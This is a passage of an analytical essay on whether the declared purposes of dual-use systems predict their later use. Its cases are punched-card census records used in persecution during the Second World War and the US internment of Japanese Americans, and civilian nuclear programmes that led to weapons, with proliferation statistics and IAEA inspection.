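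To count, a clerk laid a card on a hard rubber plate and pulled a handle that brought down spring-loaded pins, one for each square. Each pin sat above a small cup of mercury wired to a circuit. The card pushed back any pin that hit solid paper, but a pin over a hole went through into the mercury and closed the circuit, which moved a dial forward by one. With relays, which are switches in which one current controls another, Hollerith could make a dial move only for a card with holes at "native", "white" and "male".

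The sorting box had compartments with sprung lids, and clerks could connect the press to it just as they connected it to the dials. The current then released a catch that let one lid spring open. The clerk dropped the card in with the right hand while placing the next card with the left. An operator could use the box to pull out the cards of married farmers over 40, an example given in the Computer History Museum's *Making Sense of the Census*.

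A census needed the sorting box because clerks counted in stages. They might count a district's cards by sex and race while sorting them by occupation, which left the piles ready for the next count. Selecting people with particular characteristics was therefore an ordinary step in counting them. The cards had no names on them, but the district code and number on each card led back to one line of a written return, which gave the person's name. Hollerith wanted the code and number so that clerks could trace misplaced cards, but anyone who also held the returns could use them to turn a pile of cards into a list of names.

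The electric sorters of the 1920s were much faster than earlier machines. *Inside card sorters* (2016) describes how they used one sensor and one electromagnet to drop each card into a pocket according to the digit in a single column. Putting cards in order by a three-digit number took three runs, one for each digit, but pulling out everyone with a particular code in one column took only one.

Hollerith won the 1890 census contract in a contest that used 1880 returns from St. Louis. According to the history magazine HistoryNet, his method took 72.5 hours to capture the data, against 100.5 and 144.5 for two rivals, and 5.5 hours to tabulate it, against 44.5 and 55.5. Making the cards therefore took about 93% of the time under his system. Once an office had made them, it could answer each further question with very little extra work.

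Hollerith was already describing uses beyond the census in his 1889 article. The US Army's medical office was using his cards for 40,000 to 50,000 health records a year, New York City was about to use them for its death records, and he expected death rates by occupation to interest life insurers. The New York Central Railroad began using the system to process freight waybills in the mid-1890s, and insurers became customers over the following two decades. Railways needed totals of weight and money as well as counts, so Hollerith had to supply a tabulator that could add. As with the bicycle, part of the change in use came with a change in hardware. The company he founded in 1896 later merged with others and became IBM in 1924. By then, business accounts were a far steadier source of income than a census every ten years.

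### The German censuses and IBM's subsidiary

Germany took a census in June 1933, less than five months after Hitler became chancellor. Like earlier German censuses, it included a question on religion. IBM's German subsidiary, Dehomag, had the contract to process the returns for Prussia, the largest German state. *An Unexpected Answer*, an essay on a personal website and not a strong source, puts the output at 450,000 cards a day. At that rate, processing the cards for Prussia's roughly 40 million people would have taken about three months.

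The 1933 census could identify only people who gave their religion as Jewish. From 1935, Nazi law defined Jews mainly by their grandparents, about whom no earlier census had collected data. In the census of May 1939, officials therefore gave every household an extra card, to be returned in a sealed envelope, on which people stated whether each of their four grandparents was Jewish. Dehomag's machines could have tabulated ancestry in 1933 just as well as religion, but the government did not choose to ask about grandparents until 1939.

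German statisticians were often eager to help Hitler's government. Responsible Data's *Dangerous Data* quotes one of the most senior, Friedrich Zahn, praising the regime as "statistics-friendly".

In *IBM and the Holocaust* (2001), the journalist Edwin Black argued that punched cards were central to the persecution because they let the regime identify Jews quickly and on a national scale, and that IBM's managers in New York shared the blame. Many historians accept that German offices used the machines widely but think Black overstated the machines' contribution to the killing. Gestapo offices drew up deportation lists largely from the residence files of the local police and from card indexes that they required Jewish organisations to maintain. By the time mass deportations from Germany began in October 1941, the authorities had forced many Jews out of the homes where the 1939 census had recorded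 them, but police residence files recorded each new address.

Events in Paris support the historians. On 16 and 17 July 1942, French police arrested 13,152 Jews, more than 4,000 of them children. The police worked mainly from a paper card index of foreign Jews kept by André Tulard, an official at police headquarters. Tulard had arranged copies of his cards by name, nationality, occupation and street. This made a sorting machine unnecessary, though each card had to be written several times, which was practical for a few hundred thousand people but would not have been for a nation.

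### The Netherlands, Belgium and France

The Netherlands had the most thorough population records of the three countries. H. W. Methorst, the head of Dutch statistics, reported in 1938 on a new system that would follow each person "from cradle to grave", simplify the work of town halls and help social research. DataEthics' *Population Improvement 2.0* adds that he wanted statistics to serve the planning and improvement of the population, an aim many people then thought respectable. Dutch officials completed the register before the Germans invaded in May 1940. J. L. Lentz, who ran it after Methorst, also designed an identity card that was very hard to forge. The card became compulsory only under the occupation.

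In January 1941 Arthur Seyss-Inquart, the head of the German administration, ordered everyone with at least one Jewish grandparent to register. Almost nobody seems to have refused. Of the 160,820 people who registered, the Germans classed 140,001 as Jews. Lentz's office in The Hague turned the registration forms into a special card index, with the help of 25 typists from the Jewish Council, the body through which the Germans gave orders to Dutch Jews. The work took months, and the German security police grew impatient and told the town halls, province by province, to send in lists of their Jewish residents.

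A sorting machine was of little use here, because the order required Jews to identify themselves. At 150 cards a day each, the 25 typists could have typed two complete sets of 160,820 cards in about 86 working days. The existing register mattered more, because officials could check claims against it and mark the cards they already had. But the decision to look for Jews came from a new controller, who used the records and staff he had taken over.

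*The Dark Side of Numbers* (Seltzer and Anderson, 2001) compares death rates in the three countries. The table combines those rates with figures and descriptions from *The Holocaust in the Netherlands and the Rate of Jewish Survival* (Croes, 2006), which took them from earlier historians, mainly Hans Blom.

| Country | Jews in the country | Share who died | Population records | German administration |
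|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 140,000 | 73% | Almost complete, with identity cards that were hard to forge | Civilian, with a strong SS presence |
| Belgium | About 66,000 | 40% | Less efficient | Military |
| France | About 320,000 | 25% | Less efficient | Military, alongside the French government at Vichy |

The ranking fits the idea that better records led to more deaths. Seltzer and Anderson also noted that Jewish refugees in the Netherlands, mostly from Germany, died at a lower rate than Dutch Jews, and thought the best explanation was that the refugees had avoided registering. Croes found no such difference between German and Dutch Jews nationally. German Jews did survive more often in Amsterdam, but they held influential posts on the Jewish Council there, which may have protected some of them for a time.

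The countries differed in too many other ways for three death rates to settle the matter. The SS had more power in the Netherlands than in Belgium or France. The Netherlands also had few forests to hide in and bordered only Germany, occupied Belgium and the sea. In France, the Vichy government cooperated in deporting immigrant Jews but for a time resisted deporting French-born Jews. Organised resistance came later in the Netherlands than in Belgium, where Jewish groups had links to the resistance by 1942.

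### One register, different survival rates

Croes and his colleague Peter Tammes looked at differences within the Netherlands, where everybody had registered in the same way. They found surviving copies of the town halls' lists for 306 of the 496 municipalities with Jewish residents, covering 126,619 people, and matched the names by computer against a memorial book of the dead. A misspelt name or wrong birth date could make a victim look like a survivor, so they got a national survival rate of 29.6% instead of about 27.1%.

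The share of Jews who survived ranged from 20% in the Dutch province of Drenthe to 56% in Zeeland, although Zeeland had only 174 people on the lists. In Amsterdam, where more than half of Dutch Jews lived, it was 25%. Neighbouring towns could differ just as much. In Winterswijk 19% of 260 Jews survived, and in Aalten 59% of 78. Belgian cities varied too, from 35% in Antwerp to 65% in Liège.

The two researchers tested several explanations on the 47 municipalities with at least a hundred Jewish residents. Fewer Jews survived where more of the local police were pro-German, and more survived where there were more Catholics or more Jewish converts to Christianity, whose friends and relatives may have helped others hide. Neither a pro-German mayor nor a high vote for the Dutch Nazi party made a significant difference.

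Croes thought the hunt for people in hiding deserved more attention. About as many Jews hid in the Netherlands as in Belgium, but the police and their helpers caught at least 12,000 in the Netherlands and at most 8,240 in Belgium. In Amsterdam, a group of 54 Dutch Nazis working for bounties caught about 8,370 Jews, some of them in hiding. The security police office in Maastricht recorded only 52 arrests of Jews from April 1943 until the liberation. JTA's *In eye of Nazi storm, Dutch Jews found unlikely refuge* (2014) reports that about 10% of Jews in hiding were caught in Limburg, the province that includes Maastricht, roughly a third of Amsterdam's rate. The lists didn't show where families were hiding, so by then the police depended on informers and their own persistence.

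To study who hid Jews, the political scientist Robert Braun mapped 93% of Dutch Jews in *Religious Minorities and Resistance to Genocide* (2016). He found that those who lived near a church of the local religious minority were more likely to escape deportation. Catholic churches had this effect in Protestant regions and Protestant churches had it in Catholic ones, so the cause was probably minority status rather than either faith. Braun thinks that minorities were more likely to sympathise with other threatened groups and could organise in secret more easily because their members were close-knit. The result also held when he compared places within the same municipality, which rules out many differences between towns as the cause.

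The best-known comparison of two towns in this work is less reliable than the statistics. In *Protectors of Pluralism*, Braun contrasts Almelo, where Catholic chaplains helped Jews hide and 42% survived, with Borne, five kilometres away, where only 22% survived. Croes gives nearly the same survival rate for Almelo but 33.7% for Borne, which would cut the gap by more than half. Croes's list included only 95 Jews from Borne, so a few mismatched names would noticeably change the town's rate.

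Croes concluded that registration cannot explain the low Dutch survival rate, because survival varied greatly within the country while registration did not. But this shows only that registration cannot explain the differences within the Netherlands. It may still help explain why survival was lower there than in Belgium. No Dutch province reached the Belgian average of 60%, even on figures that run slightly high, and leaving out Amsterdam raises the Dutch rate only to about 36%. Something seems to have lowered survival almost everywhere in the Netherlands, and the register is a plausible part of it, along with the stronger SS presence and the shortage of places to hide. The studies do show that registration alone fell far short of making death certain, and that the people who held the lists, and their neighbours, still made a great difference.

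### René Carmille

France had no national population register in 1940. René Carmille, an army comptroller and an expert on punched cards, began to build one that autumn as head of a new statistical service at Vichy. He gave each person a thirteen-digit number that encoded their sex and status and their year, month and place of birth, and included a serial number. This became the French social security number.

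Besides his declared purpose, Carmille secretly wanted to know where discharged soldiers lived so that France could call them up against the Germans. The armistice had closed the army's recruitment offices. In July 1941 the service surveyed the occupations of people of working age in the unoccupied south. Question 11 asked whether the person was "of the Jewish race". Carmille had tried and failed to keep it off the form.

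Marginal Revolution's blog post *Hacking the Nazis* (2017) repeats the popular story that Carmille reprogrammed his machines so that they would never punch the answers. Nobody has found any tabulation of them. But according to *La Jaune et la Rouge* (2020), the magazine of the engineering school where Carmille studied, officials did use the answers once, to excuse from compulsory youth camps some young men who had declared themselves Jewish, so the answers remained available, at least on paper.

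There is better evidence that Carmille obstructed a separate project. In June 1941 Vichy ordered Jews to declare themselves to the local authorities, and the government's office for Jewish affairs asked Carmille's service to process about 110,000 of the forms. He insisted on running the operation himself, then cited technical difficulties and gave spoken instructions to go slowly. After almost three years his staff had produced one unfinished table, without names, of Jews by sex, nationality, occupation and area. The Germans arrested Carmille in February 1944, and he died at Dachau in January 1945.

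Seltzer and Anderson judge Carmille's earlier work more harshly, listing him among statisticians who used the political climate to propose large new data collections and so exposed vulnerable people to greater risk. Their criticism has some merit. His service checked the details on a new national identity card and had the number he had devised stamped on it, which made the card harder to forge. It also helped run a system that required people to report each change of address. Clerks handled reports on about 4.4 million people who moved in 1942 alone.

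The use of Carmille's files in Algeria suggests why both views are partly true. After the Allied landings of November 1942, the French military took over his service's Algiers office and used its records to raise an army, much as he had planned. But in Algeria the first digit of the identification number he designed had separate values for Jews, whose French citizenship Vichy had revoked, and the army put Algerian Jews into separate labour units under harsh conditions. Carmille could slow the work in his own offices, but he could not control how others used the finished files.

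Carmille's delays probably explain little of the lower death rate in France, because the Paris police had Tulard's index and did not need the machines. They do show that a regime with the machines and the data can still fail to get what it wants if the people who run them refuse to cooperate.

### The American census in wartime

US law promised that census answers would remain confidential. On 9 December 1941, two days after the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor, the Census Bureau issued the first of several special reports on people of Japanese ancestry, based on the race question in the 1940 census. In January 1942 the bureau gave the army on the West Coast counts for each census tract, an area of a few thousand people. It later provided maps showing how many Japanese Americans lived on each city block, and sent Calvert Dedrick, one of its most senior technical staff, to San Francisco to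 help. The army then removed about 120,000 people from their homes, most of them American citizens.

The machines mattered a great deal in this case. The 1940 census covered about 132 million people, of whom about 127,000 on the mainland were of Japanese ancestry, roughly one in a thousand. A 1940 law had required the Japanese-born immigrants among them to register as aliens, but nobody had ordered the American citizens, who were the majority, to identify themselves. Finding the whole group's census records and counting them block by block would have been very slow by hand, but punched cards made it routine.

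Seltzer and Anderson call such detailed local counts *mesodata*, to distinguish them from national totals and individual records. Block counts contain no names, so the bureau could say it had kept its promise. But an army that plans to clear a neighbourhood mainly needs to know where people live and how many there are.

The bureau's director, J. C. Capt, had been willing to let defence authorities check individual records even before the law allowed it. In March 1942 Congress passed the Second War Powers Act, which suspended census confidentiality for the war. The bureau denied for decades that it had released any names, and as of 2001 Seltzer and Anderson had found no definitive evidence that it had. In 2007 they reported that in August 1943 the bureau had given the Secret Service the names and addresses of 79 people of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area, about a week after the Treasury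 asked for them.

### Function creep

Writers on privacy call the extension of a system beyond its original purpose *function creep*. Koops (2021), in *The concept of function creep*, observed that hundreds of publications used the term every year but that nobody had written a paper about the concept. Koops defined it as a change in a data-processing system's proper purpose that transforms the system without people noticing and is open to challenge for that reason. On this definition, each step looks like a small extension of the last, and people recognise only later that the system has become something different.

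The American case fits the definition well. Within twenty months, the Census Bureau went from national totals to tract counts, block maps, and finally names. The Dutch case does not fit, because Seyss-Inquart announced the new use openly, by decree, after an invasion. The difference matters for forecasting because a watchful public might notice and resist small extensions, but has no such chance when an army takes over the register.

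An essay from the AI Now Institute argues that function creep, usually seen as an exception, should be expected because the possibility of adding functions is a core feature of algorithmic systems. Hollerith's contest figures support this, because the cards took far more work to make than to reuse. Still, most registers are used mainly for the purposes their founders declared. Jews made up fewer than two in a hundred people in the Netherlands, and town halls went on using the register for ordinary business throughout the occupation. A forecaster who had put 96% on the declared purpose would have scored very well by share of use but missed the use that mattered most. Scoring by share of use works for telegraph traffic, but it is a poor guide where a rare use can kill people.

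Laws against reusing data for a new purpose help in ordinary times, but Congress suspended the American law and an occupying army could ignore the Dutch laws. Seltzer and Anderson therefore say the ultimate safeguard is not to collect or keep the dangerous information. Soon after the war, the Dutch authorities removed religion from the census and the population register. In 1978 France banned storing personal data on race, religion or political opinions in computers.

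Leaving race and religion off a form may not protect people, because persecutors have sometimes chosen victims by characteristics that seem harmless, such as living in a city or having an advanced education. It also removes data that programmes to redress past discrimination depend on, which is why advocates for some vulnerable groups in the United States and Britain have been among the strongest supporters of collecting it.

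## Nuclear reactors and enrichment plants

Governments that supplied nuclear reactors usually asked recipients to make promises about their use, which sellers of telegraph wire and card sorters did not. An international agency has checked many of these promises since the late 1950s. Scholars have also compiled statistics on well over a hundred countries, so we can estimate how often nuclear capacity led to weapons, the use people feared most.

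### Why one plant can serve both purposes

A reactor produces heat by splitting atoms, mainly of uranium-235, which makes up about 0.7% of natural uranium. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238. In a reactor, some of the uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium, which can fuel reactors or bombs. This happens even if the operator wants only electricity. The plutonium stays in the spent fuel until a reprocessing plant separates it chemically, which is difficult because the fuel is intensely radioactive.

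An enrichment plant raises the share of uranium-235, usually by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges. According to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, fuel for power reactors typically contains 3 to 5% uranium-235. About 20% is the lowest practical level for a weapon, and weapon-grade uranium is usually above 90%.

These percentages make reactor fuel look further from a bomb than it is. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, 7 are uranium-235. If a plant loses none of the 7, it has to remove about 825 atoms of uranium-238 to reach 4%, and only about 167 more to reach 90%. By this count, a plant that makes reactor fuel has already done more than four-fifths of the sorting that a weapon needs. Engineers measure the effort differently and get a somewhat lower figure, though still well over half.

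Enrichment and reprocessing both began as military technologies (Carlson, 2022), and the power industry took them up later. A state that has either is said to have *nuclear latency*, meaning it has the plants and skills to make nuclear weapons but has not made them. It would still need a bomb design and a way to deliver the bomb. But Fuhrmann and Tkach (2015), in *Almost nuclear*, treat making the plutonium or highly enriched uranium as the hardest step, and most specialists agree.

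### CIRUS

In April 1956 Canada agreed to supply India with a 40-megawatt research reactor as foreign aid. The United States sold India the heavy water that the reactor needed to run on natural uranium. The reactor became known as CIRUS, from the initials of the countries involved. India promised Canada that it would use the reactor and all its products for "peaceful purposes only". The agreement didn't provide for inspections, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) didn't exist until the following year.

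CIRUS started up in July 1960 at Trombay, near Bombay, and by 1965 India had a reprocessing plant on the same site. Homi Bhabha, who ran the Indian programme, had a civilian reason for wanting plutonium. India has little uranium but a great deal of thorium, and he planned to use plutonium to start reactors that would eventually turn thorium into fuel. China tested its first bomb in October 1964, and within weeks Prime Minister Lal Bahadur Shastri let Bhabha's scientists begin work on a nuclear explosive, which he described as peaceful. India had agreed to take the reactor eight years earlier, so the capacity came first and a rival's move then changed what India wanted from it, as Dafoe's competitive account predicts.

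In 1970 the American government told India that it would regard using CIRUS plutonium in any explosive as a breach of the heavy-water contract. Pierre Trudeau, the Canadian prime minister, wrote to Indira Gandhi in October 1971 that Canada would reconsider its nuclear cooperation if India used Canadian equipment or material for an explosive. Gandhi replied that neither government could change the terms alone and that there was no need to discuss a hypothetical case. On 18 May 1974 India set off a device containing about 6 kilograms of CIRUS plutonium under the desert at Pokhran and called the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion".

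The phrase "peaceful nuclear explosion" was less absurd then than it sounds now. The United States had set off 27 nuclear explosions between 1961 and 1973 to test whether they could dig harbours or release natural gas, and the Soviet Union had a larger programme of the same kind. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which India refused to sign, promised countries without nuclear weapons a share in the benefits of peaceful explosions. The 1956 agreement did not define "peaceful". Canada argued that a device that can dig a harbour can also destroy one, so a promise that allows nuclear explosives rules out almost nothing. Canada seems to have had the better argument about what the promise was for, though India could fairly say that Canada should have put that in the agreement. Raja Ramanna, who led the team that built the device, said in 1997 that the test had been a bomb and was "not all that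 peaceful".

A stated purpose as broad as "peaceful" predicts very little, as with Morse's "transmission of intelligence". The usual measure of actual use would also make India's promise look better kept than it was. CIRUS ran for fifty years, until the end of 2010, and for much of that time it was used to produce medical isotopes and train engineers. The 1974 device used less plutonium than the reactor could make in a year of steady running.

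Canada suspended nuclear cooperation within days and ended it in 1976. The main exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group and began requiring buyers to rule out any nuclear explosive, whatever they called it. The US Congress went further in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978. Under the act, a country without nuclear weapons must accept IAEA inspection of all its nuclear activities before it can make a cooperation agreement with the United States, and exports stop if it tests a device (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

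### How many capable states built weapons

Fuhrmann and Tkach listed every enrichment or reprocessing plant they could confirm from at least two independent sources. They found 241 plants, whose construction began between 1939 and 2012. Thirty-one countries had at least one, and ten of those built nuclear weapons: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, China, Israel, India, Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea. A forecaster who knew only that a country had such a plant should therefore have given it a 32% chance of building weapons.

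This figure overstates the effect of capacity, because many of the states built the plants in order to get weapons. The United States, for example, built its plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford for its bomb programme. Fuhrmann and Tkach judged that 22 of the 31 countries had at least one plant with a military purpose. All ten countries that built weapons must be among the 22, because they made their bomb material in such plants.

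| Countries with enrichment or reprocessing plants | Number | Built weapons | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 31 | 10 | 32% |
| At least one plant with a military purpose | 22 | 10 | 45% |
| Civilian plants only | 9 | 0 | 0% |

Purpose therefore looks like a much better predictor than capacity alone. But part of the difference comes from how the researchers classified the plants. They counted a plant as military if, for example, it made or was meant to make material for bombs, which historians often learned only decades later from archives, defectors or inspectors. A government's statements when it opens a plant are a much less reliable guide. In 21 of the 31 countries, the government built at least one plant in secret, without declaring its purpose. Nine countries are also too few to show that purely civilian plants don't lead to weapons. Even if each country had a 28% chance of building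 weapons, there would be about a one-in-twenty chance that none of them did.

The base rate also depends on which countries count as capable. It falls to 14% if the count includes all 69 countries that have built a research reactor. Some political scientists have scored capability by industrial indicators such as steel, engineers and electricity. On one of those scales, Colombia and Peru had the highest possible score in 2001, although neither could make bomb material. Loose counts also appear in public debate. Sagan (2010) criticises a 2005 Greenpeace statement that 35 to 40 countries could build atomic weapons within several months. The statement distorted a remark by Mohamed ElBaradei, then the head of the IAEA.

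### Does civilian help lead to weapons?

The base rate doesn't distinguish countries that wanted a bomb before they built plants from those that came to want one afterward. Researchers tried to make this distinction in three statistical studies, but their results differ, partly because each study counted something different.

Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, assembled more than 2,000 bilateral agreements on civilian nuclear cooperation signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received such help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to succeed in them, especially when they also faced military threats. Fuhrmann concluded that even training scientists or supplying research reactors raised the risk. His short case studies covered India and Pakistan. On this view, nuclear skills acquired for peaceful purposes make a bomb cheaper to build, and so more tempting in a crisis.

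Kroenig (2009), in *Importing the Bomb*, looked only at what he called sensitive assistance: help with designing or building nuclear weapons, large amounts of weapon-grade material, or help with enrichment and reprocessing plants. Twelve countries received it. Kroenig followed 156 countries from 1945 to 2000 with a hazard model, which estimates how much a factor changes the yearly risk of an event that hasn't happened yet. After he allowed for wealth, industry, rivalries, alliances and type of government, sensitive assistance raised the risk of acquiring nuclear weapons by 711%, to about eight times the risk without it.

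That figure is very uncertain. Kroenig's reported statistical margin implies that the true multiple could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 28. Only nine countries acquired weapons in those years, and only three of them (China, Israel and Pakistan) had received sensitive assistance. Industry mattered more than foreign help, as countries above a modest threshold of steel and electricity production had roughly thirty times the risk of acquiring weapons of those below it.

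Suppliers may also have helped the countries that already wanted the bomb most. France, for example, gave Israel a reactor, a reprocessing plant and a weapon design. Kroenig tried to account for this by pairing each recipient with a similar country that got no help, and the estimated effect grew to more than 1,200%. But he could match countries only on things he could measure, such as wealth and rivalry, not on how badly their leaders wanted weapons. His more useful check compared 18 countries that already had weapons programmes. Among them, sensitive assistance raised the risk of success by 338%, with a margin of error from almost no effect to about seventeen times the risk. So when several states want the bomb, capacity probably helps to predict which of them will get it.

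Kroenig and Fuhrmann disagree about CIRUS, the donated reactor that produced the plutonium for India's first nuclear explosion, though neither names it. Kroenig left out research and power reactors as less relevant to weapons, so his data count India as having had no sensitive help. Fuhrmann's broader measure includes help with such reactors. Kroenig was also one of the four scholars who replied to Fuhrmann in *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010).

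*The Perils of Predicting Proliferation* (Montgomery and Sagan, 2009) argues that the whole field has serious problems. The dates when weapons programmes began and ended are ambiguous, and researchers seldom checked whether choosing different dates would change their results. The studies also left out prestige and the power of bureaucracies, which may influence governments as much as threats do.

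Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, counted only reactors that generate electricity and compared countries' yearly chances of starting a weapons programme between 1954 and 2000.

| Definition of an energy programme | With one | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Power reactor operating | 0.17% | 0.25% |
| Power reactor operating or under construction | 0.51% | 0.20% |

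The answer depends on whether a half-built reactor counts as an energy programme. Over thirty years, the second row would mean that a country with an energy programme has about a 14% chance of starting a weapons programme, and a country without one has about a 6% chance. These percentages are based on only 15 starts of weapons programmes. One of the 15 was in a country with an energy programme if half-built reactors don't count, and four were if they do. Iran is one of the four, although work on its only power reactor had stopped when its weapons programme began during the war with Iraq. Without Iran, the link is no longer close to statistical significance.

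Miller then controlled for wealth and industrial capacity, since rich industrial countries are more likely to have both reactors and the means to build bombs. Under the broader definition, energy programmes raised the odds of starting a weapons programme by 40%, which could not be distinguished from chance with so few cases. Industrial capacity multiplied the odds by more than seven. The estimated effect of energy programmes was negative in seven of his nine models. He acknowledges that his tests could miss a real effect because there were so few events. Countries that pursued weapons alongside an energy programme succeeded in four of nine cases, compared with three of eight for those without one. Counting North Korea among the countries with an energy programme would change those rates from 44% and 37.5% to 50% and about 29%.

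Miller thinks that energy programmes make bombs easier to build but make detection and sanctions harder to avoid. A country with power reactors buys from foreign firms, accepts inspectors and attracts spies, and it could lose its fuel supply if other countries impose sanctions. In 1977–78, for instance, a country that relied on light-water reactors could buy fuel from few suppliers other than governments that opposed new weapons states. Iraq shows how a country without an energy programme can escape notice. Iraq was already working on enrichment in secret when the CIA reported in 1983 that the agency could identify no Iraqi weapons programme, and judged that Iraq would need to import a large reactor to get a bomb in the 1990s.

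These results can be reconciled. Power reactors alone add little to the risk, at least under the rules governments have built around them, but enrichment and reprocessing plants add a good deal. Fuhrmann's agreements range from student exchanges to plants that can make bomb material, and more than twenty of the countries that signed agreements on nuclear power never began building a power reactor. Miller's study leaves out research reactors, so it doesn't address the risk of another case like CIRUS.

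Eliza Gheorghe, in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (2019), counts seven states that acquired nuclear weapons in the early Cold War, two in the late Cold War, and one since, while another gave up its weapons. She attributes the decline to the great powers' growing control over who could buy nuclear technology, and expects it to reverse as they cooperate less. If she is right, the 32% base rate combines periods with different risks, and forecasters should not apply it unchanged to the future.

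### Japan, Brazil and Libya

Japan has had the means to make bomb material for about half a century. France helped it build a reprocessing plant in the 1970s, and at the end of 2024 Japan owned about 44 tonnes of separated plutonium, with roughly 8.6 tonnes in Japan and the rest in Britain and France. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms as enough to make a first bomb possible, so the stock in Japan alone would be enough for about a thousand bombs. Japan has nevertheless kept to its declared civilian purpose.

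Japan's lack of nuclear weapons may not count against Dafoe, even though its neighbours China, Russia and North Korea all have them, because its alliance with the United States provides some of the protection that its own weapons would. Kroenig also found that countries allied with nuclear powers were less likely to acquire weapons, though the evidence for this was weaker than for industry. If the alliance ended, Japan would have more reason to use its plutonium for weapons. Fuhrmann (2026), in *Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?*, argues that Japan, Germany and the Netherlands can get some of the benefits of nuclear weapons without building them, because other governments know that they could build one quickly, but that they must also persuade others that they aren't already doing so. If that is right, latent capacity is useful in itself, and governments don't state this use when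 they apply to build the plants. In their 2015 paper, Fuhrmann and Tkach found that countries with enrichment or reprocessing plants but no weapons were nearly 40% less likely to become targets in military disputes, though they called this evidence preliminary.

Brazil came closer to a bomb. In 1975 it signed a large deal with West Germany for reactors, enrichment and reprocessing, over American objections. Meanwhile, the armed forces ran a parallel programme without international inspection, in which the navy developed centrifuges. Military rule ended in 1985. The constitution of 1988 restricted nuclear activity to peaceful purposes, and in 1990 President Fernando Collor publicly closed a shaft that the military had dug for a nuclear test. Brazil and Argentina, which had feared each other's programmes, set up a joint agency in 1991 whose inspectors check both countries. Brazil kept its centrifuges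 and now uses them to make reactor fuel. The same technology was put to a different purpose when control of it changed, as the social shaping account predicts. But the rivalry with Argentina was fading at the same time, and on Dafoe's account that would also have reduced the pressure to build a bomb.

Libya intended to build a bomb but had very little capacity to do so. Muammar Gaddafi tried to get one from the 1970s on and had the oil money to pay for it. From the late 1990s he bought centrifuge parts and a weapon design from the network of A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani engineer who had taken centrifuge designs from a Dutch firm that worked for a European civilian enrichment company. In October 2003 a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya was intercepted, and that December Gaddafi gave up the programme. Inspectors found much of the equipment still in its packing cases. Libya had few engineers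 who could make it work, and after some thirty years of trying to get a bomb, it had not enriched any significant amount of uranium.

Winner claims that bomb material requires a guarded, centralised organisation under any kind of government. This has been true of every country that has made weapon-grade material, whether a democracy or a dictatorship. But the Khan network showed that the claim does not extend to the designs, which one employee could copy and sell.

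### What inspectors can see

The IAEA checks declared purposes through a system called *safeguards*. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a country without nuclear weapons agrees to declare all its nuclear material and the plants that handle it. Inspectors then visit, count the fuel rods, weigh and sample the material, and leave cameras and seals to show whether anybody has moved anything between visits. For each plant they compare the books with the stock:

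material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The result should be close to zero but is never exactly zero, because all measurements contain errors. The errors are tiny at a research reactor, but a large reprocessing plant may separate 8 tonnes of plutonium in a year. An error of 1% there would be 80 kilograms, ten times the amount the IAEA treats as enough for a first bomb. Inspectors at such plants therefore also rely heavily on cameras, seals and constant presence.

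Until the 1990s inspectors mostly checked that declared material was where the state said it was. Iraq had signed the treaty, and inspectors regularly visited its main nuclear site at Tuwaitha and correctly reported that no declared material was missing. But Iraq had not declared a much larger programme, some of it on the same site. It tried several enrichment methods in the 1980s before settling on one that used large electromagnets. The outside world learned how far the programme had got only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. Kroenig cites estimates that Iraq had spent many billions of dollars on it.

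The IAEA's member states then gave it the authority and tools to look for undeclared nuclear activities. Inspectors began to wipe dust from surfaces and send it to laboratories, where a single particle can show the uranium's enrichment level. They also used satellite images and intelligence from member governments. In 1997 the agency adopted the Additional Protocol, under which states also report activities such as uranium mining and centrifuge manufacturing, and inspectors can visit other places at short notice. About 140 states have accepted it. Some proposals for inspecting large AI data centres borrow from this system.

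The new approach had an early success in North Korea. In 1992 the government said that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once. The IAEA analyzed samples and found evidence of more plutonium than North Korea had admitted, possibly enough for one or two bombs. But the inspectors could not make North Korea explain the difference, and it went on to test a weapon in 2006. By showing that the declaration was false, inspection made it much more informative about intent, but it did not give anybody control of the plants.

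### Iran

Iran had some of the same reasons as other countries for a civilian programme. RSIS (2026), a Singapore school of international studies, notes that Russia has more than 40% of the world's enrichment capacity, and that governments are considering building their own plants in case supply is interrupted. Iran's only working nuclear power station, at Bushehr, runs on Russian fuel. But in 2002 an opposition group revealed that Iran was building an undeclared enrichment plant at Natanz, and inspectors later found evidence of organised work on weapons before 2004.

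In 2015 Iran agreed with six powers to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% and to accept wider inspection. President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in 2018, and Iran began to exceed its limits the next year. By June 2025, the IAEA estimated, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which no power station needs. By the atom count above, a plant that has reached 60% has done more than 99% of the sorting needed to reach 90%. American intelligence agencies judged in March 2025 that Iran was not building a weapon, while Israel's government said it was close to one. The two governments had much the same facts about the plants but disagreed about what Iran's leaders intended.

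On 12 June 2025 Iran told the IAEA about another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it the next day, but Israel began bombing that morning, and the United States later joined in. Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the 12-day campaign destroyed or badly damaged Iran's other enrichment plants. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports further strikes on nuclear sites in a second war, which began on 28 February 2026. Latency had not protected Iran, which had not met Fuhrmann's second condition of convincing its enemies that it would stop short of a bomb.

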